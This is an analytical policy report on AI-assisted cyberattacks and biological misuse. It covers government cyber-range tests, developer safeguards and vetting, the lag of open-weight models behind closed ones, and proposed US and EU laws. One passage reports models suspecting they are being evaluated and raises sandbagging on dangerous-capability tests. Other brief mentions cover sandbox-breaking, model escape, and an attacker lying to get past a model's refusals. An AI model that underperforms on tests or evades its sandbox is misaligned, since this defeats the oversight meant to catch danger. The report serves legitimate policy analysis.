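The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders. The models started with access to the network, and setting off an alert had no consequences. If each of the 32 steps had carried a 5% chance of alerting someone who would cut the intruder off, only about 19% of attacks would have gone unnoticed (0.95³²). A model that succeeded 60% of the time without defenders would then succeed about 12% of the time. An attacker who targeted 50 companies at that rate could still expect to break into about six. Many organisations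 also have nobody watching their networks at night.

Zero Energy, the network in the December tests, partly fills this gap. It had automated protection on its computers, strict separation between its parts, and no planted route for an attacker, so the models had to invent their own methods. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per success, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

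AISI listed many reasons to interpret the result cautiously. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. One important Windows protection was also off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the tests do not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

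Results from another tester suggest that evading detection is a separate skill that has improved less than finding and exploiting flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws in individual exercises, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If evasion continues to lag, security teams that monitor for intrusions will remain valuable even as models get much better at breaking in.

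### Finding flaws and fixing them

A defender can use the same model to find a flaw before an attacker does. AISI tried this on a test version of its own research platform. It reported that in two weeks, staff working with frontier models found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start on a much larger scale. It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, some decades old, and decided not to release the model to the public. It gave technology companies access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later restricted GPT-6 Astra over similar concerns about hacking.

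Anthropic's own count of "thousands" of discoveries is a poor measure of how much safer anyone became. A better measure would include how many flaws the companies repaired, and how many of their customers installed the repairs before an attacker found the same flaws. It is a little more encouraging that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos among the misuse it detected up to August 2026. We would expect this if the restriction worked, but it doesn't show whether attackers did just as well with weaker models.

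The head start may have been short. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills by July 2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. If that gap also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and open-weight developers might take longer to match it.

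Project Glasswing is an attempt to give defenders the better access that Kapoor and colleagues had assumed they would keep. But defenders also have to fix the weaknesses they find. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi told The National that AI has made finding weaknesses cheap, "while fixing them still runs at human speed".

A security update can help attackers for a while, because they can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose a hospital installs updates 30 days after they come out. If criminals need 30 days to turn an update into a working attack, the hospital is just in time. If AI cuts their time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. A software company may manage that, but a hospital that has to interrupt care to restart its equipment will find it much harder.

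Attackers can also use AI to adapt to defences. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage built agents that tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Each new detection is therefore less useful to defenders who rely on recognising known malware, so they also need to look for suspicious behaviour. Irregular's results suggest that such behaviour is still hard for models to hide.

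### What the evidence supports

Advocates of liability can find much of what they need in AI-assisted cyberattacks, including the smaller incidents on which Weil's plan depends. The victims are also alive, and some could prove how much they lost. But a court would still have to decide how much of the blame belonged to the developer. The attacker in the Mexican case used models from two companies. GTG-1002 lied to get Claude's help, so a jury might well find that Anthropic had taken reasonable care. The public also knows about GTG-1002 because Anthropic chose to disclose it. If every disclosure invited a lawsuit, developers might disclose less, a concern similar to Ramakrishnan's about testing.

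The attacks so far strengthen the case for resilience. Canadian officials report that many of the techniques and flaws behind AI-enabled attacks are well known, and that AI mainly helps attackers find and use them faster. Ordinary measures such as prompt updates, restricted access and tested backups therefore still block many attacks. The attackers who targeted the European Commission reportedly used ARTEX, a free program that directs a language model through an intrusion largely on its own. A law on model developers might not cover such a program, but fixing a flaw stops the program from exploiting it.

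The case for prevention is strongest when a quick repair would not undo the harm. Binance could replace its customers' coins in two days, but nobody can compensate a patient who dies because a hospital's computers fail during an emergency. Water and power failures can also kill people before engineers restore the supply. SC Media lists Monterrey's water utility among the organisations that the Mexican attacker infiltrated. Controlling a utility's pumps is much harder than getting into its files, but a model has completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of industrial systems, so the gap may be shrinking.

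Slow repairs also favour prevention, because defenders need more time to fix flaws and a delayed release gives it to them. A developer that loses sales by waiting may not wait long enough, which is a reason to make early access for defenders compulsory. Slow repairs are a weaker argument for permanent restrictions, which would also keep the model from smaller organisations that need to find their own flaws.

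The record so far therefore supports spending most of the effort on defence, with temporary limits on the most capable models to give defenders time. A single attack that shut down many hospitals at once would be a good reason to reconsider. Zero Energy makes such an attack easier to imagine, although it did not test whether a model could get past people trying to stop it.

### Why biology may be different

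Attackers in the known cyber cases mostly had financial, intelligence-gathering or political motives. A thief wants his victim to stay in business and pay, and a spy wants to go unnoticed. The damage may therefore have been limited by what the attackers wanted rather than by what they could do. That makes it weak evidence that someone trying to kill as many people as possible would also do limited damage. The large number of AI-assisted thefts also doesn't show that many such people exist.

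Success in cyberattacks is also weak evidence about whether models can help someone make a pathogen, because a person still has to do the laboratory work. A model can test its code in seconds, while growing cells or producing a virus takes days or weeks. Models could improve rapidly on AISI's networks without much change in what a novice can do in a laboratory.

Biological misuse could also turn out to be worse than cyber misuse. Cyber defenders learn from a constant supply of attacks, most of them small, and can correct a bad policy after a few months. Anthropic had 832 banned accounts to study for cyber misuse, but only five notable cases in biology, none of which involved an attempted attack. A government that waited for a similar record of biological attacks might not learn what it needed to know until after the first large one.

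## Whether controls on developers keep capabilities from misusers

Before the first large attack happens, a government can require developers to keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it. Such rules rely on a chain of five steps. The developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, compares the result with a threshold, adds safeguards if the model crosses it, limits who can use the model without those safeguards, and protects the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft.

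If each of the five steps works 90% of the time and failures are unrelated, all five work together only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Even if every step always worked, the controls would cover only the developers who follow them.

### How each step can fail

Tests can miss an ability, particularly in biology. Guerra of RAND says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, "You can't test biology end to end." Cyber tests are more direct, but they still understate what an attacker could do. Help Net Security reports that, according to AISI, better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could each have improved the results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network.

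Models may also behave differently when tested. Anthropic's two newest models more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic worries mainly that this makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict. But a model that underperformed on a test of dangerous skills would also pass when it should fail.

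A threshold is of little use if it is too vague for anyone to tell when a model has crossed it, or if the developer moves it as its models get close.

Safeguards can fail because someone gets around them or, more mundanely, because nobody turned them on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 11 months the company's biological classifiers did not cover its contractors' exchanges with its models. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. An outside auditor might have caught the lapse sooner.

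Access limits fail when the developer approves the wrong person, or when a thief takes over an approved account. Theft of the weights is worse, because the thief can remove the model's refusals and run it in private. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that the company has postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to better protect its weights, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is alarming, though it is high partly because Anthropic looked for issues. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the first model's answers, which developers call distillation.

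### Thresholds in practice

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. It had reserved these protections for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. In July 2025 OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI rated it "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do so.

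Both companies therefore acted out of uncertainty, without proof of danger. They may have been wrong about novices, since the laboratory trial of models from the same period found no clear benefit for them. Still, the drawbacks of a false alarm, paying for classifiers and keeping some scientists from answers they needed, were fairly minor, whereas a missed danger could have caused irreversible harm.

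In August 2026, OpenAI likewise could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was "Critical" in cybersecurity, the company's highest level. In September it went further and rated the model Critical, the first to reach that level. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), which reports the test described earlier, gives the rating some independent support. OpenAI nevertheless released the model, with restrictions on its most dangerous uses, so preventing misuse depends on whether the safeguards and access limits work.

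Anthropic now has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It used them in its September 2026 system card, the report it publishes on a new model's abilities and risks, and again in November, when it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Expert teams used the model to write research plans, and no plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier.

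Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of these documents, agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what number would have changed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a revision of the threshold for novel weapons. The revision may well be an improvement, but a company that writes the threshold, runs the test and grades the answer can hardly expect outsiders to trust the result. It could set a score in advance, for example that CB-2 applies once two of three independent panels rate a plan above 5 out of 10.

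### Vetted access and wrongful refusals

Because biology is dual-use, a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop many scientists. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them want a weapon. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else will block about 10,000 innocent people, or more than 1,000 for each attacker it catches. These figures are invented, but any filter for a very rare kind of user has this problem.

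Anthropic's adjustments suggest that its early filters were much too broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, its most capable widely available model at the time, by about 85%. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than the version before it. If the August level had held until then, Fable 5.2 would block only about nine of every 100 biology requests that the original filters blocked (100 × 0.15 × 0.6). Anthropic says that the November safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, which, if true, would mean that the extra blocks had added no protection.

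When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). A student revising for an exam may not notice the difference. The switch mainly hinders people whose work most resembles an attacker's, such as the technician whose virus cultures kept dying, or a security tester who must show that a flaw is exploitable before a hospital will pay to fix it.

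OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all offer vetted access, checking some users before giving them advanced capabilities. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names: Fable, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos, with fewer, for approved users. Organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*. Amodei said in June that AI companies could "piggyback" on the rules that pharmaceutical companies already have for handling dangerous materials.

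Vetting should work well for a large drug company, which has staff to fill in the forms. It works less well for an independent researcher who finds software flaws in her spare time, or for a small laboratory in a country where the developer has no contacts. Those left without access can lose a considerable benefit. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the measures of flaws found in its scans compared with the previous version. Anthropic's partial solution is to restrict the task instead of the person. Its business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the vetting programme if they use it inside a product that scans code for flaws.

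Vetting works better against the disturbed loner described in Amodei's essay than against a trained insider. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he was such an insider, and he would have passed almost any credential check. The chikungunya grant application, which described researchers linked to a military institute as civilians, suggests that the purpose of work abroad is hard to verify. Developers therefore still have to monitor accounts after approving them, and some companies with secret research will dislike this.

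### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Controls on developers achieve little if an attacker can download an equally good model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren wrote in June 2026 that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies no longer believed it possible to limit powerful hacking abilities to benign users.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills, as does a Lyptus Research study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

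| Estimate | Skills | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus, 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On long attacks through simulated networks, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. By AISI's measure, the lag has shrunk since 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag grew slightly over a partly overlapping period.

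The true lag could be longer than these figures indicate. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and argues that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. A sudden advance also lengthens the lag for a while. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. GLM-5.3, released in August, was the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's October comparison. It matched the closed models from around the start of the year, before Mythos Preview appeared.

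Other results suggest a smaller gap between restricted and open-weight models. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models attack two simulated company networks. According to *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report by Mediafax, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%, at a fraction of the cost. The gap was wider on the harder network, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

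AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the best closed model can complete tasks about 55% as long, and one seven months behind, about 36% as long. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards therefore has to use a noticeably weaker model.

The weaker assistant, however, is unlikely to refuse. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 before its weights became public (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot monitor its use. Running a large model usually requires rented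 servers, whose owners might notice misuse, but that protection is temporary too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year.

### What a lag of four to seven months allows

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Suppose defenders learn about a dangerous ability when a closed model first shows it, and need *D* months to prepare. If open-weight models gain the same ability *L* months later, and the controls on the closed model work until then, society is exposed for *D* − *L* months, or not at all if *D* is smaller than *L*. Without controls, it would be exposed for the full *D* months.

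For much ordinary software, *D* is smaller than *L*. During a lag of four to seven months, a browser that updates weekly could receive about 17 to 30 rounds of fixes, and a company that updates its servers monthly would have four to seven. But if a hospital can restart each of its machines only once a year, and spreads the restarts evenly, it would fix about 33% to 58% of them before the lag ended.

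Some evidence suggests that defenders make use of a head start. According to a study summary quoted by Mediafax, 13 large American firms with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed about 120% more flaws than a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. That was about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on a base of 29, which would come to nearly 1,900 across the 13 firms over four months. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%, or about 600 flaws on the same base. Anthropic also chose the firms that got early access, and customers may not have repaired the flaws that were disclosed. Still, even the lower figure is a real benefit, and it is the best public sign so far that a head start helps.

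Defenders have much less time once a fix is public. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the gap between the day Mozilla publishes a fix for Firefox in its public code and the day users receive it. They gave the AI model GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to develop an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Opening a malicious web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

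The $1,000 is the cost per attack after preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, and a similar sum on Google Chrome without success. The recent Firefox attacks also depended on a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Still, an open-weight model months behind the frontier could use a repair to build an attack within two days. A long lag behind the frontier does not protect users between a fix becoming public and reaching them. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster.

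A lag of four to seven months would be too short to develop a vaccine at the speed achieved for COVID-19. About 11 months passed between the publication of that virus's genetic sequence and Britain's first authorisation of a vaccine, and making and distributing enough doses took months more. Vaccine makers also cannot begin a specific vaccine for an engineered virus until someone has identified the virus. If an AI company discovered that a model could design one, they still would not know which virus to expect.

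A lag is more useful for stockpiling against known diseases. Suppose a country wants 60 million doses of an existing vaccine and its factories can make 5 million a month. It would have 20 million doses after four months and 35 million after seven, if it orders on the first day and the factories are idle. Governments seldom act that quickly. A more realistic use of the time would be to buy protection that works against many pathogens, such as masks. The lag in biology is unknown, because AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about others.

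### Design tools and the limits of compute thresholds

Some of the most worrying biological abilities may come from biological design tools rather than general-purpose models. These tools are AI models trained on data such as genetic sequences, and they help scientists design proteins and, perhaps eventually, whole organisms. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished their risks from those of language models, which mainly make existing knowledge accessible to more people. Design tools could help people who are already skilled make something worse than any known pathogen.

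Design tools can easily fall outside rules based on computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each unit of data. A general-purpose model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion pieces of text, would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold in California's SB 53. A design tool with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion units of genetic sequence, would need about 6 × 10^22, one two-thousandth as many. The design tool could still be more dangerous in the hands of a virologist, because it is trained entirely on biological data.

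President Biden's 2023 order on AI tried to address this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, reports that developers have since built genomic models above the lower threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act does not cover models used only for scientific research. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

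General-purpose models can also fall below a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, 17 times fewer than SB 53's threshold. It scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index than Grok 4, a closed model that took an estimated 5 × 10^26. The Grok figure is speculative, but the difference is too large for a modest error to matter. A threshold that once covered every leading model may now miss the open-weight models that make capabilities spread. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models also leaves out open-weight ones.

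Lowering the threshold for everyone would bring in many small developers whose models are harmless. NTI's *Risky Business* suggests that regulators also consider the kind and amount of biological data used to train a model. Pannu and colleagues propose testing models before release for specific abilities that could help cause a pandemic. Testing is more direct, but regulators need something simple, such as a data rule, to decide which models to test. Neither approach helps much with tools already published, and Sandbrink found that academics and companies had released most design tools openly. Preventing misuse of those tools depends more on checks on DNA orders.

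### Delay or displacement

Nobody yet knows whether controls on closed models delay misuse or merely send people to other models. According to The Irish Times, researchers at Cambridge found that militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The militants evidently did not depend on a single developer, but this does not establish whether they switched because a model refused them, or whether the next model was as useful to them.

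A trial with three groups could measure how much capability an attacker loses by switching from a restricted model to an open-weight one. One group would have only the internet, another the best open-weight model, and the third a restricted model with its safeguards off. All three would do harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. If 5% of the internet group and 20% of the restricted-model group succeeded, the restricted model's uplift would be 15 percentage points. If 7% of the open-weight group succeeded, controls would be keeping 13 of those points from attackers until open-weight models caught up. If 19% succeeded, controls would be keeping back only one point, and scientists would be putting up with refusals that gave almost no protection.

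The timing of real attacks would also help show whether controls delay misuse. If they do, attacks that need the skills of Mythos Preview should become common when open-weight models acquire those skills, rather than soon after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. The run of AI-assisted attacks on governments in October and November loosely fits that pattern, but officials have mostly not identified the models involved, and some of the attacks may not have needed such skills.

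Investigators could help show whether controls on developers keep capabilities from misusers by recording which models they find on suspects' devices. Developers could help by telling investigators which of those suspects they had already banned. Restriction would be working if most banned users gave up or settled for a clearly worse model, but not if they moved to an open-weight model within days and did equally well, however good the developer's own safeguards were.

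## How much a preventive law should demand

Developers adopted most of their current safeguards voluntarily, so they can drop them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, and it would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It also pointed out that governments had done little to regulate AI and that tests for dangerous abilities were often inconclusive.

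Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its point about competition is hard to dismiss. Suppose three developers sell equally capable models. If one withdraws its model for six months, its customers move to the other two, and so does anyone planning an attack. The firm that withdrew loses six months of revenue, and the public is hardly safer. If a law makes all three withdraw their models for that time, none loses customers to the others, and an attacker has to wait unless he can use an open-weight model.

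Companies sometimes accept delays without a law. Anthropic, for example, has postponed training its next model. But a company that sets its own delay can also end it when a rival catches up.

The same reasoning applies between countries. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei, in an outline for legislation published on 30 November 2026, still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A national law can't make a foreign developer pause, though it can set conditions for foreign models sold in the country.

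### What the American government asks for now

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, setting up voluntary vetting for advanced models, according to *AI Legislative Status*, a summary by the law firm Buchanan. Developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences, permits or preclearance.

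In practice the government seems to go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing law would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Export laws exist to control what foreigners can obtain. They give companies no safety standard to meet, and the public can't easily tell why officials stopped one model and allowed another.

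In September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external auditors. The following month the White House launched a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

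Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed the deadline would presumably face political pressure but no fine. Unless the government supplies a common standard, each auditor will check a company against rules that company wrote.

### The options in order of strength

The table lists laws and proposals from the least to the most demanding, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Level | Law or proposal | Main duty or power | Status |
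|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53 | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| Audits | Illinois's SB 315 | Outside auditors check compliance every year | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| Duties with fines | EU AI Act | Developers assess and reduce systemic risks | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Power to block | Anthropic's draft bill | A court can halt a model for a few named dangers | Circulated to lawmakers |
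| Power to block | FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department can stop a dangerous model | Introduced in July; since revised |
| Power to block | SAFE AI Act | The same, plus binding standards and government testing | Discussion draft |
| Approval | MONITOR Act | Developers need permission before each release | Introduced on 3 December |
| Prohibition | Sanders-Casar bill | Nobody may build superintelligence | Sponsors plan to revive it in January 2027 |

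None of the federal proposals has passed. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists them with 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Trump could also veto a bill. The federal proposals therefore need Republican support, which favors the milder ones regardless of their merits.

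### Disclosure

California's first attempt was much stricter than the law it has now. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to assess their risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee the developers.

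Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power and ignored how people used them. He argued that a small, specialised model might be more dangerous than a large one, and that the bill would have imposed strict standards on a large model even when it was used for harmless tasks.

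SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also uses computing power to decide which models it covers, but it demands much less of their developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* sets out the main duties. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk and review it every year. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on what the model can do, and a large developer must also summarize its risk assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

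The usual objection to disclosure laws is that companies can comply formally without changing their behavior. Under SB 53, a large developer has to follow its framework, but it writes the framework itself and can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which the law did not forbid.

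The penalty is also small. In the earlier example, a filter would cost a developer $5 million a year. If the developer promised the filter in its framework and then left it out, it would save money even after paying the penalty for one violation, though it would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

Incident reports could be the most useful part of a disclosure law, because nearly everything the public knows about AI-assisted attacks comes from companies that chose to disclose them. But in most cases, SB 53 counts something as a critical safety incident only if someone has died or been injured, or a catastrophic risk has materialised. On a plain reading, Anthropic would not have had to report the 2025 espionage campaign. A law meant to gather evidence about misuse should also cover near misses and smaller crimes, and give some protection to companies that report them promptly.

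### Independent audits

An auditor addresses one kind of paper compliance by checking whether a company does what it has promised. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* recounts how Illinois passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026 over the opposition of campaigners against AI regulation. Tam notes that its annual independent audits of compliance begin in 2028.

Anthropic's biological filters did not cover its contractors for 11 months, a lapse that an audit might have caught. An annual audit on a fixed date would have had an 11 in 12 chance of falling within the lapse. If the auditor noticed the problem, the company would have learned of it after five or six months on average. With an audit every six months, at least one would certainly have fallen within the lapse, and the first would have come three months after it began on average.

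The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have required audits twice a year by "independent verification organizations", which are government-licensed private bodies. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a developer that failed to report a hazard the auditors found would have faced a penalty of $1 million per violation. The article also quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to the data that developers would have to share.

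Others thought the draft too weak. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay that broadly welcomes it, points out that if an audit goes badly, "the release ships anyway", and the company faces only publicity and penalties. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change what companies do unless the law also gives somebody other tools. A paper she co-wrote warns that audited companies may come to influence their auditors. The danger is greater if a developer picks and pays its own auditor, who then has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

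### Duties with fines

Besides honesty about safety, the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk to evaluate the model, try to break its safeguards, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

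The largest fine under the European law is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €30 billion in revenue, that is €900 million, which is more than most safeguards cost. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that Congress is still debating.

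The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to divide each systemic risk into tiers, to decide in advance which tiers are acceptable, and not to go ahead with a model whose risks exceed those tiers. But each company draws up its own tiers, and the Commission has to judge whether they are reasonable. Anthropic's shifting threshold for novel biological weapons suggests how hard that judgement will be for an official who knows the model less well than its developer does.

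Unlike a detailed duty, a broad duty to reduce risk does not go out of date when somebody invents a better safeguard, but it leaves a company unsure whether it has done enough. Large companies can pay lawyers to guess what the regulator will accept, while smaller ones may keep their models out of Europe.

### The power to block a model

Several American proposals would let the government stop a model from being sold or used. They differ in who decides and on what grounds.

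Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, leaves the decision to a court and confines it to the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He also fears that a weak law would use up current political interest in AI and prevent a stronger one. Amodei's outline of 30 November goes further than his company's draft and includes independent testing, government authority to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators working inside the companies.

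Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to replace the safety provisions of their June draft. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and has higher tiers for developers that spend more on AI development. All covered developers would have to publish reports on their models and disclose incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version, a developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and submit to a yearly audit.

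According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties. The word "imminent" could make this power hard to use against misuse. Suppose stopping a model for a month costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits but removes the risk of an attack that would do $1 trillion in damage. On expected value, the Secretary should act if the chance of the attack that month is above 1 in 1,000, but few judges would call that chance imminent. By the time there was evidence of a particular plot, the attacker might already have the advice he needed.

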